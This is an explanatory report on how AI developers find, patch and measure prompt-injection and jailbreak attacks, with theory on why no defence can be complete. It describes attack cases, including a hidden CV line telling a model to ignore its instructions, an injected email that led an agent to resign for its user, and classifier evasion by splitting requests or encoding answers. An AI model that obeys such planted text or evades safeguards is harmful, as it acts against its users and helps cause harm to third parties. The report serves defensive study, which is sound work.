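# Vulnerability management for prompt injection and jailbreak attacks

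## Prompt injection, jailbreaks and the software practice they are compared with

A large language model continues the text it receives. An application built on one, such as an email assistant, a coding agent or a customer-service chatbot, sends the model a long passage called the prompt, then displays or acts on what the model writes next. Prompt injections and jailbreaks are attacks made through the prompt. A prompt injection is text that makes a model override instructions it should follow. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. Developers handle both much as software firms handle security flaws. They look for attacks that work, change the product to stop them, and watch it in use for signs of more. Software firms call this cycle vulnerability management.

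### Direct and indirect prompt injection

A prompt usually combines text from several sources. The company behind the product writes standing instructions, called the system prompt. The user types a request. The software then adds material it has fetched, such as web pages, emails, files or the output of other programs. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers construct injections, represents the whole prompt as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the fetched data. The model should follow s and u and treat d only as information. In an injection, an attacker gets their own text into u or d, and the model then acts against s or what the user wanted.

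Vendors rank the sources of a model's input by authority. The model developer's hard rules come first, followed by the instructions of the platform, those of the application's builder, and the user's message. Retrieved documents and web pages have no authority. Lower-ranked text should not override a higher-ranked instruction, however official the text sounds, and an injection breaks that rule.

In direct injection, the attacker is the user. Suppose a shop instructs its support chatbot to recommend the shop's own goods, and a customer gets around this by wording a message so that the bot recommends a competitor. This harms the shop slightly.

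In indirect injection, the attacker puts hostile text in content that the model reads on someone else's behalf. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 essay by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives a harmless example. A recruiter's software uses a model to score whether each CV meets a job's requirements. An applicant with no access to that software hides a line in their CV telling the model to disregard its instructions and put them through to interview, and the model does so.

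Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Promptware Kill Chain* that the user is the attacker in direct injection and the victim in indirect injection. Indirect attacks also scale better, since one poisoned web page can reach every user whose assistant retrieves it. The harm depends on what the product can do. An assistant that only writes summaries can mislead its reader, while one with access to email or payments may send messages or spend money for the attacker. David C tells designers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the product's tools, because current models have no firm boundary between instructions and data.

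### Jailbreaks

A jailbreak targets the rules at the top of the ranking. Developers train models to decline some requests, from help with weapons to mild ones like swearing, and a jailbreak gets past that training. In role-play, an old method, a user asks the model to play a foul-mouthed character, and the model swears even though it would have declined a plain request to do so. If the answer does harm, it mostly harms third parties rather than the user.

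| | Direct injection | Indirect injection | Jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who attacks | The user | An outsider who plants text in content the model reads | Usually the user |
| Who suffers | The company whose instructions the model overrides | The user, and anyone whose data the product can reach | Third parties, if the answer helps someone do harm |
| Which rule breaks | The application's instructions | The rule that fetched content has no authority | The developer's ban on certain kinds of help |
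| Harmless example | A support bot recommends a competitor | A CV with hidden text wins an interview | A model swears in character |

People confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, has a test that maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces: if nobody joined trusted and untrusted text, the attack is not prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis make nearly the same distinction. A role-play trick sent to a model with no system prompt has no trusted instruction to override, so they count it only as a jailbreak. Brodt and colleagues treat injection and jailbreaking as two steps of one attack. Injection delivers the attacker's text to the model, and jailbreaking overcomes the model's refusal to act on it. The attacker can skip the second step if the model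 would have complied anyway. They also call it jailbreaking when a model does what the system prompt forbids, which Damianakis and Psounis would call injection. Anyone comparing success rates from two papers has to check which definition each one uses.

### Universal jailbreaks

Anthropic's post *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes three kinds of jailbreak, which differ greatly in how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the safeguards would have blocked only out of caution. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour. A universal jailbreak, which worries Anthropic most, is a reusable method that works across a range of forbidden requests.

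Universal jailbreaks are more dangerous than narrow ones because serious harm usually takes many answers. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with its September model, OpenAI says it expects that an attacker seeking biological weapons would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over several steps, so it is less worried about a single response that gets past one layer of defence. An attacker with a universal jailbreak can keep asking questions, while one with a narrow jailbreak has to find a new trick for each step, and each failed attempt gives the developer a chance to notice. Anthropic's researchers, quoted by VentureBeat in 2025, wrote that universal jailbreaks "effectively convert models into variants without any safeguards".

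In a trial whose results it published in 2025, Anthropic gave outside testers ten forbidden questions and counted a jailbreak as universal only if the model answered all ten in detail. Its standing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. A draft severity scale that Anthropic published in July 2026 has four components: the jailbreak's breadth, how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how much effort an attack then needs, and how easily someone could obtain the method. Under the draft, a narrow jailbreak can still rate highly if its one output is harmful enough, such as an undiscovered critical flaw in widely used software. The argument from many steps applies poorly to indirect injection, because an agent can do the damage by forwarding a confidential file once.

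In June 2026 the distinction became a matter of government policy. Amazon researchers had reported a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, and on 12 June the US government put export controls on that model and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic switched both off for all customers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) called the method narrow and non-universal and disputed that such a finding justified a recall. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert who said the company was not paying her, and she doubted that it described a jailbreak. Willison (2026) quotes her account that Fable 5 declined to review some code for security issues and then agreed to fix the same code. She considers fixing code ordinary defensive work. Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique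 in over 99% of cases but raises more false alarms during routine programming. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported Fable 5's return on 1 July.

### The layers an attack must pass

The first obstacle to an attack is the model's own training. Developers teach models to refuse, and strengthen the refusals with adversarial training, which trains the model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Astra with a second, stricter boundary, which the company can switch on for accounts that look risky.

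Classifiers are separate models that back up the main model by flagging or blocking suspect inputs, outputs or actions. Astra has several. One kind monitors the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests harmful content is coming, the system pauses the text and a second check decides whether to block it or let it continue. Another kind, which is fast but crude, scans every conversation for biology and cybersecurity topics. It passes what it flags to a slower "safety reasoner", which classifies the response against a list of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk. Anthropic reports that its first generation of classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% on an unguarded model to 4.4%.

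Limits on tools do not depend on anyone recognising the attack. David C wants ordinary code, with no language model in it, to restrict what a product can do. He favours a rule, which came out of an exchange between Willison and another developer, that a model's privileges should drop to those of any party whose text it processes. An assistant that reads mail from strangers then loses access to any tool that a stranger should not control. Such limits, which keep the harm small even when an attack succeeds, are called containment.

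In the last layer, the developer monitors accounts over time by searching telemetry, the records of how people use a deployed system, for signs of attack. OpenAI may send an account that crosses a risk threshold to deeper automated review and sometimes to a human. It can then tighten the safeguards for that account, restrict it or ban it. Vetted researchers can apply for looser settings. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, and concedes that customers dislike this. Attackers seldom succeed on the first try, so David C advises operators to log failed tool calls as an early warning.

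These layers do not cover both kinds of attack equally well. Banning an account stops a persistent jailbreaker, but in an indirect injection the account belongs to the victim. Tool limits do not help against a jailbreak that only produces dangerous text. Published scores often cover only one layer. For example, OpenAI ran its main jailbreak tests of Astra on the bare model, without the classifiers that guard it in production. When developers say they have patched an attack, they may mean a change at any layer: retraining, a new classifier, different instructions or a restricted tool.

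### The life of an ordinary software flaw

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, a flaw that security specialists have known about for nearly thirty years. Programs use the language SQL to give commands to a database. A carelessly written website inserts visitors' input directly into these commands, so a visitor who types SQL can read or change the whole database. Suppose a researcher finds this flaw in the search box of a popular web-shop program.

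At that moment only the researcher knows about the flaw. According to the security firm Cogent, at discovery nobody has notified the vendor, and the flaw has no identifier or patch. Security people call this a zero-day because the defenders have had zero days to repair it. If a criminal had found the flaw first, they could be using it against shops, and nothing would be stopping them.

In coordinated disclosure, the researcher reports the flaw privately to the vendor, and the two agree on a time for the repair and keep the details private until then. CERT/CC, a US coordination centre for security flaws, offers in its guide *What is CVE?* to help finders who have trouble reaching a vendor.

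Next, the flaw gets an identifier in the public catalogue kept by the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program. The catalogue has one record for each disclosed vulnerability, according to the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*. IBM's *What is CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures)?* reports that 389 numbering authorities in 40 countries assign the identifiers. Many software vendors assign them to flaws in their own products. If the vendor is unwilling or can't be reached, the researcher can ask MITRE, the authority of last resort. MITRE says that finders sometimes have the identifier before the flaw is public. The identifier lets everyone be sure they are discussing the same flaw, but it does not fix the flaw, and NIST, the US standards agency, says that the numbering authorities do not help with patches.

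The flaw also gets a severity score, usually under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10 and helps administrators decide what to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that Anthropic explicitly modeled its jailbreak scale on CVSS.

Meanwhile the vendor writes the patch. The right patch for SQL injection is a parameterised query, which sends the visitor's input to the database separately from the command. As David C explains, the database can then never treat that input as an instruction. This one change protects that search box against every SQL injection, including those not yet discovered.

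A patch protects an organization only after it is installed. In Infosec Institute's *How to reserve a CVE*, finders therefore withhold the details until a patch exists and administrators have had a chance to apply it. Attackers can sometimes work out an attack from the public report or the patch itself, so in the final stage administrators watch for attempts against machines that still run the old version. They also check their logs in case somebody used the flaw before anyone reported it.

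### Measuring attacks

An exploit for a software flaw of this kind either works or doesn't, but the same attack text can fail against a language model once and succeed later, because models choose their words partly at random. The basic measure is therefore the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Since real attackers try more than once, testers also report success at k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, success at k equals 1 − (1 − p)^k.

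In OpenAI's internal tests of indirect injection, Astra withstood 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the formula above, the remaining 0.21% failure rate gives an attacker about an 88% chance of at least one success in a thousand independent attempts.

Treating attempts as independent is an idealisation, because attackers learn from failures and some targets are easier to attack than others. Gray Swan, a firm that tests models for security, ran a separate set of indirect injections against Astra and estimated an average success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts, against 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If all the scenarios were equally hard, 8.5% would mean a chance of roughly 0.6% per attempt. The same average could also come from a system in which attacks succeed nearly every time in eight or nine scenarios out of a hundred and never in the rest. An operator would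 want to know which is true, since in the second case a few more attempts would not change the success rate and the weak scenarios would need repair at once.

A success rate also depends on which attacks were used. Most come from red teaming, which means attacking a system with its owner's consent to find weaknesses. In automated red teaming, a model does the attacking. A static test runs the same fixed set of attacks against every model, while an adaptive attacker studies the particular defence and revises the attacks in response. OpenAI's static jailbreak test used prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the prompts in the high-risk biology category, and Astra refused 97.3%. Training on similar prompts could explain part of that increase, so OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker whose output it had kept out of training.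 Held-out attacks like these are the usual way to test whether a fix generalises.

Even a good result on held-out attacks covers only attacks that somebody has already found. Damianakis and Psounis put the number of possible texts just 50 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one) at around 10^250, far more than any search can cover. When OpenAI tested Astra before release, it found no material regressions on old jailbreaks, but searches for new techniques turned up additional jailbreaks, for which the company then built mitigations. There may also be unknown attacks, which work but which the defender has not yet seen. They are the counterpart of the software zero-day. A patch for a known attack may also stop many unknown ones by removing a weakness they share, as the parameterised query does, or it may stop one trick and leave similar ones working.

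## How developers say they find, patch and monitor attacks

Most public knowledge of how developers find, patch and monitor attacks comes from the developers themselves. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have each published accounts of their process. These accounts are good evidence of how the process is meant to work, including which teams search for attacks, what they can change, and sometimes how long a change takes. They are weaker evidence that the process works, because each company chooses which tests to run and which results to publish, and no company can count the attacks it has missed.

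### OpenAI's cycle for the Atlas browser

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, a model views pages, clicks and types in the user's own browser, often with access to the user's logged-in accounts. Any email, calendar invitation or forum post the agent opens may contain an injection. In December 2025, OpenAI shipped a security update to Atlas because its automated red teaming had found a new class of injections. OpenAI explained the work in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025).

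OpenAI trained the attacking model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. This method suits tasks with late and infrequent feedback, such as finding the long attacks OpenAI was looking for. An injection meant to make an agent send an email or transfer money may need many steps, and whether it succeeded is clear only at the end.

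The attacker can also test an injection before settling on a final version. It sends a draft to a simulator, which runs the browser agent as if the agent had come across that text and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker then revises the draft and runs the simulation again, several times. The record is far more useful than a pass-or-fail result. Outside attackers lack the agent's full reasoning because OpenAI does not show it to users.

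In one attack found through this process, the attacker model planted an email in a user's inbox containing instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email, treated the instructions as authoritative and resigned on the user's behalf instead of writing the reply. According to OpenAI, earlier automated red teaming mostly produced simple failures, such as a particular phrase in the output or a single unwanted tool call, while this attacker led agents through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps. Some of its strategies had not appeared in OpenAI's human red teaming or in outside reports.

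OpenAI then used the email to strengthen Atlas. The company trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, prioritizing the attacks that currently succeed. The aim is for the agent to ignore the planted instructions and continue with the out-of-office reply. OpenAI released a version trained this way to all Atlas users.

OpenAI also uses the record of an attack to improve safeguards outside the model, such as monitoring and the safety instructions in the model's prompt. In the resignation case, an engineer might ask why no monitor detected a letter the user never requested, or whether the agent should have stopped to check. OpenAI designs its agents to ask for confirmation before some consequential actions, including sending an email. It advises users to read those requests carefully and to give narrow instructions, since an agent with broad instructions is easier to divert.

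OpenAI also looks for attacks by real criminals across its services and can add them to the same cycle. If a criminal began sending resignation emails, staff could add the technique to the cycle, imitate it and change the defences.

OpenAI's account shows that the company found a serious attack and shipped a new model in response. It does not give the number of attacks found, the time from discovery to update, or the success rate of the resignation email attack before or after retraining, so it is unclear how much safer Atlas became.

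### Kinds of patch

The Atlas update combined a retrained model with changes to the system around it. Developers have five main kinds of repair, which differ in how quickly they can be deployed and how many attacks they cover. Where the companies give no times, the speeds below are inferred from what each change involves.

| Patch | Speed | Reach | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | Slow | Every product that adopts the new version; perhaps similar attacks too | Behaviour may change elsewhere |
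| Updated classifier | Often 1 to 10 days | Attacks that resemble the training examples | More harmless requests blocked |
| Changed instructions | Fast, as no training is needed | Products that carry the instructions | Sometimes worse work on the task itself |
| Restricted tool or output | Fast if a setting controls it | Every attack that needs the blocked route | A lost feature or an extra confirmation |
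| Action against an account | Fast once the account is flagged | One account, whatever technique it uses | Some legitimate users meet refusals |

The best figures on patching speed are for classifiers and come from Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers its safeguards against models helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. When someone reports a jailbreak, Anthropic can have language models write many variations on it and train a new classifier on them. Building the classifier takes 30 to 40 minutes and testing it one to two hours, though release can take days. Attacks that expose a fundamental weakness may need a new kind of defence, which takes weeks to months.

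To test the method, Anthropic's researchers divided about 16,000 red-teaming prompts by date. They trained on variations of the earlier half and tested on the later half, where the attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. But the rate of false positives (harmless requests that the classifier flags) rose from 17.9% to 21.5% on one set of advanced biology questions. Anthropic thinks training on more harmless biology would probably correct this.

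Such corrections can take a while. Fable 5, released in June 2026, hands blocked requests to a less capable model. Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, and it made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In August it changed the biology safeguards, which reduced handovers on biology queries by about 85%, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Before that, people who asked about symptoms or lab results often got the weaker model.

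Changing the instructions takes fewer resources but is less dependable. Microsoft (2025) uses a technique called Spotlighting, in which software marks outside text, for example with a special character between the words, and the system prompt tells the model not to obey marked text. Microsoft says its versions of the technique differ in how well they prevent injection and how much they affect the model's work on the text. Instructions can also help against harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt on the company's own website improved how the model handled such requests. A business that builds on the same model with a different system prompt may not get that benefit.

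Restricting a tool or an output can guarantee that a particular attack won't work. Microsoft calls such defences deterministic, and distinguishes them from probabilistic ones, which make an attack less likely to work. After the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported that an injection could leak a user's data through an image in the assistant's answer, Microsoft blocked that route. It then blocked related routes, such as certain untrusted links, so an injection can't leak data through them, whatever its wording.

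A deterministic fix can also be narrow. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a central policy engine that lets Google's staff change rules about links and tools without retraining anything. For urgent cases, they can write a "point fix" that blocks text matching a set pattern. This is the quickest repair Google describes, but an attacker may get past it by rewording the text. The Microsoft fix lasts longer because it removes something the attacker needs.

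Developers can also act on accounts, which does not require them to understand the attack technique. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company turns on Astra's stricter refusals for higher-risk accounts and has its monitors look at more context. OpenAI also expected Astra's safeguards as a whole to slow or stop some legitimate work at first, including defensive cybersecurity.

### Regression tests

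Software teams run regression tests after each change to check that old flaws have stayed fixed. Language models need these tests too because retraining changes the whole model at once, so training against new injections could weaken resistance to older jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra showed no material regressions on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods.

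OpenAI said it aimed for all the earlier jailbreaks to "remain covered", but it does not define the phrase. It could mean that Astra itself refuses, or only that some layer of the system stops the attack. On OpenAI's cybersecurity jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves classifiers and monitoring to handle the other 8.5%.

Randomness makes these tests harder to interpret than ordinary software tests. If an old jailbreak now works once in fifty attempts, a test that tries it twenty times has about a 67% chance (0.98^20) of missing it, and the developer will then record it as fixed. Repeating each attack many more times makes a miss less likely, but the number of extra runs grows with the collection of attacks.

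Old tests also stop measuring progress. OpenAI has dropped two earlier sets of injection tests from its system cards because recent models pass nearly all of them. Such tests are still useful for checking that old fixes work, but a perfect score is weak evidence that a model resists newer attacks.

Gavish describes a related test that measures the effect of a single patch. Google's staff run simulated attacks against Gmail, Docs and other Workspace products with the new defence on and then with it off. The difference shows what that defence contributes when the other layers are also running. The attacks are synthetic variants of ones Google already knows about, so the result applies most directly to attacks similar to those.

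### When retraining a classifier was not enough

Retraining a classifier helps only if it receives the content it needs to judge. Anthropic published its first Constitutional Classifiers in January 2025. One read the user's input and the other read the model's output. Staff wrote a "constitution" describing forbidden and permitted content, and language models generated training examples from it. To cover a new threat, staff could revise the constitution and generate more examples.

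Further testing exposed two weaknesses in this arrangement. Attackers could split a forbidden request into pieces and scatter them through harmless-looking material. They could also get the model to answer in disguised language that seemed innocent to a reader who had not seen the question. The output classifier did not receive the question, so more training examples might have helped it detect some common disguises, but it would still have lacked the context needed to recognize such answers.

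Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++ therefore uses an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer as the model writes it, together with the conversation that led to it. Red teamers had found 13 high-risk jailbreaks in 695,000 queries against the earlier pair of classifiers, and they found 2 in 226,000 queries against the exchange classifier. A jailbreak counted as high-risk if it got answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

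The exchange classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair, so Anthropic added a lighter classifier that screened everything first and passed on only the suspicious tenth or so. In the final version, the first check is a probe, a very simple classifier that reads the main model's internal activity and adds almost no compute. In a trial on a month of real traffic ending on 1 January 2026, the final system flagged 0.05% of queries, compared with 0.38% for the 2025 original. Red teamers made 198,000 attempts to break it over about 1,700 hours and found one high-risk jailbreak.

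Anthropic calls this the strongest robustness of any system it evaluated, but a count of one jailbreak is weak evidence for that. At the old pair's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced between three and four. If discoveries were independent, there would still be about a 12% chance of finding one or none at that rate. Anthropic also changed the bounty and the questions between rounds. The evidence is firmer for the intermediate version, which had the low-compute classifier in front. Testers found 5 high-risk jailbreaks in 569,000 queries, compared with nearly 11 expected at the old rate. Yet Anthropic reports in a footnote that experts working outside its bounty programme found universal jailbreaks of that same version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

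### How the published processes differ

OpenAI and Anthropic disagree somewhat about whether people or automated systems find better attacks. When Anthropic released protections for its browser agent with Claude Opus 4.5, it wrote that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks. OpenAI updated Atlas after a trained attacker model found prompt injections, including strategies that OpenAI's human testers had missed. Both companies use both methods, but neither has published a comparison that gave people and automated systems equal time and access.

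Anthropic said in its 2025 safeguards report that it paid specialist firms to watch public forums and black markets for universal jailbreaks and for credentials stolen from customers who have looser safeguards. It also runs slower, more powerful classifiers over past conversations. These can outperform live classifiers because they don't have to return results while a user waits.

Google's process most closely resembles ordinary vulnerability management. The company collects attacks from human red teams, automated red teams, outside researchers in its reward programme and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack, check whether it duplicates a known one, classify it by technique and impact, and assign someone to deal with it. They then generate variants with a tool called Simula and hold some back to test the retrained defences. The catalogue is internal, so other companies cannot look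 up an entry as they could a CVE.

Microsoft focuses more on what happens after an injection succeeds. It designs products assuming that some injections will get through, and it counts one as a vulnerability only if it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user did not intend. Under that rule, an injection that only changes the wording of a summary may need no patch. Microsoft also leaves part of the monitoring to customers. Its Prompt Shields classifier, which it keeps updating with new techniques, can send alerts to the console where a company's security staff track other attacks.

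Some manipulation is borderline under Microsoft's definition. In a separate investigation, Microsoft found more than 50 prompts from 31 companies hidden behind buttons that offered an AI summary. The prompts tried to make assistants remember those companies as trusted sources or recommend them first. They don't leak data, but they may bias the advice users get on health or money.

Anthropic publishes the most about results. It tested its browser agent with an adaptive attacker that combined known injection techniques and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Opus 4.5 without safeguards, 8.0% of attacks succeeded. The older safeguards lowered this to 7.6%, and the improved ones lowered it to 1.4%. The improved safeguards also cut the rate for Sonnet 4.5 from 13.8% to 1.9%. Better classifiers and a better response when they flag something therefore made more difference here than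 the newer model did. Anthropic does not publish the details of its weapons threat models or its arrangements for models running on other companies' platforms.

Google's and Microsoft's accounts give no attack success rates or repair times for these defences. Gavish reports that training has reduced successful attacks on Gemini without making it worse at routine tasks, but gives no figures. OpenAI publishes success rates for Astra, but not for the Atlas update. Some of this secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed description of an unpatched weakness would help attackers, but a median repair time would help them much less.

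Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he says that developers listen to findings but dispute their severity, decide alone when to update their safeguards and do not promise to act. He also says that only OpenAI and Anthropic offer concrete routes for reporting jailbreaks. Gleave's experience concerns the stage before staff accept a report, whereas the companies' documents describe what happens afterwards.

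### Raising the cost of an attack

None of the four companies claims to be close to eliminating these attacks. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and considers it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It says its cycle makes attacks steadily harder and more expensive, and so reduces the harm they do.

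A good argument for this is that OpenAI can see the agent's reasoning, knows the defences and has enormous computing power, while an outsider usually has to learn from the product's visible behaviour. Each round of patching removes some of the easiest attacks to find, so the next attacker has to search longer with less information. The attacker model also improves as OpenAI's models do. If most injections are meant to make money, as most scams are, many will disappear once they cost more than they bring in, even if they remain possible.

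Anthropic's measurements support part of the argument. Four jailbreaks of its old classifier pair got the model to answer all eight questions, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. Only one jailbreak of the exchange classifier did the same, and it took 100 hours to find. Evading classifiers can also make the model's answers less accurate. When Anthropic tried two evasion methods on Claude Opus 4 with a set of hard science questions, accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one method and 49% with the other. Someone who gets past the safeguards may therefore get a much weaker assistant. As Anthropic acknowledges, the gap between the two methods also suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

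Hours of human effort are a poor measure of how hard an attack is to find once the search is automated. Government testers working with Anthropic built a system that automatically refines attacks, and used it to turn a weaker jailbreak into an effective universal one. OpenAI has an advantage in computing power, but well-funded attackers can use similar methods, which will get cheaper.

An attacker can spend weeks developing an injection and then send it in thousands of emails for almost nothing. If it worked at the 1.4% rate in Anthropic's browser test, it would succeed against about 14 of every thousand agents that read it. Anthropic says that even a 1% success rate is a meaningful risk. When an attack can be reused, how fast the defender patches matters as much as how much effort the attack took to develop, because each day before the patch lets the attacker reach more victims with the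 same work.

In 2025, Anthropic forecast that highly effective universal jailbreaks of its weapons safeguards would be publicly available on at most 10–20% of days. That share depends on both how often such jailbreaks become public and how long each takes to repair. If a repair takes five days, the middle of Anthropic's usual range, the forecast holds only if these jailbreaks become public no more than once every 25 to 50 days.

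## Theory: why no amount of testing shows that every attack has been found

After the right patch fixes an SQL injection flaw in a search box, nobody needs to look for more SQL injections there. Language models have no equivalent repair, partly because of how they work and partly for a statistical reason. A test that finds no working attacks only puts an upper limit on how common they are in the pool the testers sampled, and an attacker can use attacks from outside that pool.

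### The missing boundary between data and instructions

A database engine carries out instructions, but it only stores data or uses it in queries. Parameterised queries keep the two apart, and David C points out that good fixes for other old flaws also separate data from instructions. For example, some ARM processors tag memory with its purpose and enforce the separation.

A language model receives one sequence of tokens and computes which token is likely to come next. That sequence includes the system prompt, the recruiter's request and a stranger's CV. The hidden line asking for an interview differs from the recruiter's instructions only in its wording and position. Developers can label the CV as data and train the model to give priority to real instructions, but David C regards these methods as attempts to add a distinction between instructions and data to a technology that has none. *A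 Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary, and lists stronger separation as a research problem.

David C thinks a better comparison is the "confused deputy", an older term for a program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who has less. The recruiter's software can put a candidate through to interview, and the applicant, who can't, uses hidden text to get the software to do it. In ordinary software, a programmer can repair the flaw by making the program check whose authority is behind each request. A language model can't make this check reliably, because the request and any evidence of who sent it arrive as the same kind of text. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable". He tells organisations to treat injection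 as a risk that remains after every repair, and to consider not using a language model where they can't tolerate that risk.

### A guarantee and a low failure rate

This argument rules out a guarantee like the one against SQL injection, which comes from how a system is built and covers every input in advance. Models may still fail rarely, because they learn distinctions that nobody built into them, such as the difference between French and English, and they can learn to tell instructions from data with few mistakes. David C claims only that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. His argument is consistent with GPT-6 Astra withstanding 99.79% of test attacks.

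Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turned the argument into a theorem. They consider how well anyone could tell from a model's internal representation of some text whether it came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½(1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two kinds of text have identical representations and 1 when their representations never overlap. Single words certainly overlap. In their samples, 62% to 82% of the vocabulary of system prompts, depending on the model, also appeared in users' messages. In deeper layers, where the representation depends on context, Pant and colleagues assume that some overlap remains. Their measurements on a small Llama model support this: the two kinds of text moved apart in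 the early layers and partly came together again towards the output. But the overlap could be tiny. If TV were 0.999998, the error rate would be one in a million.

Another part of Pant and colleagues' proof concerns training and testing. Anyone can reword, translate or encode a request in a practically unlimited number of ways, and a developer can try only some of them. They are right that correct behaviour on the versions tried doesn't guarantee correct behaviour on the rest, however large the test. They then conclude that the model must go wrong on some version, which doesn't follow, because a model that nobody can certify might still behave correctly. In their own experiment, two small models refused the harmful request under all five attack techniques, although the attacks changed the length and wording of the replies.

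The theorem also doesn't cover systems designed to enforce the separation. A developer could process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders, or have an external program decide which tools may run. Pant and colleagues mention an early method called ASIDE, which gives instructions and data different representations from the model's first layer on. Future designs may therefore have the boundary that today's usual designs lack.

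### Limits of training

Training usually makes bad behaviour rarer without removing it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved that under certain assumptions a suitable prompt can then bring the behaviour back. They describe the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ behaves badly, P₊ behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad source before anyone enters a prompt. The prompt changes the weights. Each sentence that P₋ is likelier to write than P₊ is evidence that the text comes from P₋. A typical sentence from P₋ multiplies the odds in its favour by about e^β, where β measures how much the two sources differ. After enough of these sentences the whole model behaves like P₋. To bring its average behaviour within ε of the bad source's level, on a scale from −1 to 1, an attacker needs at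 most

(1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences. Because α appears inside a logarithm, making bad behaviour much rarer lengthens the attack only slightly. Suppose training makes the bad source a million times rarer. The bound then grows by 13.8/β sentences. Wolf and colleagues estimated β at between 5 and 20 for Llama models, so the attacker would need at most three more sentences. In their experiment, a Llama 2 chat model trained to be agreeable lost that behaviour after roughly three sentences of disagreeable text.

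The theorem requires α to be above zero and the two sources to remain distinguishable however long the prompt becomes. The attacker also needs text from P₋, which nobody can extract from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues substituted a copy of the model that they had trained to behave badly. An input classifier might well catch such an attack, because several sentences of bad behaviour in a row are fairly conspicuous. The proof shows a weakness only in the model itself, which is the first layer of defence, and does not cover the other layers.

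### Limits of filters

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, gave three reasons why filters that judge a text by its meaning can't be perfect. One is Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can decide for every possible program whether its behaviour is acceptable, so no filter can correctly sort all the code a model might write. Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't technically apply to real computers, because it concerns idealised ones with unlimited memory. But the difficulty still arises in practice, as it does for antivirus software.

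Their second reason also holds for texts of limited length. A user can tell the model to write its answer in a reversible code. A forbidden answer is just as harmful in code if the user can decode it, and the filter has no information about which codes the user can decode. Any output might therefore be an encoded forbidden answer, so a filter that must never miss one has to block everything. The proof assumes that the model can apply any code correctly and that the filter reads only the output. Anthropic's exchange classifier also reads the user's side of the conversation, and Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover such filters.

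The remaining problem is the mosaic prompt, in which a user requests the harmless parts of something harmful in separate conversations and assembles them afterwards. No filter that examines one conversation at a time can reliably stop this. But the user must already know how the parts fit together, which limits how much a novice can gain. A developer who reviews an account's whole history has a better chance of noticing the attack, unless the user spreads the requests over several accounts.

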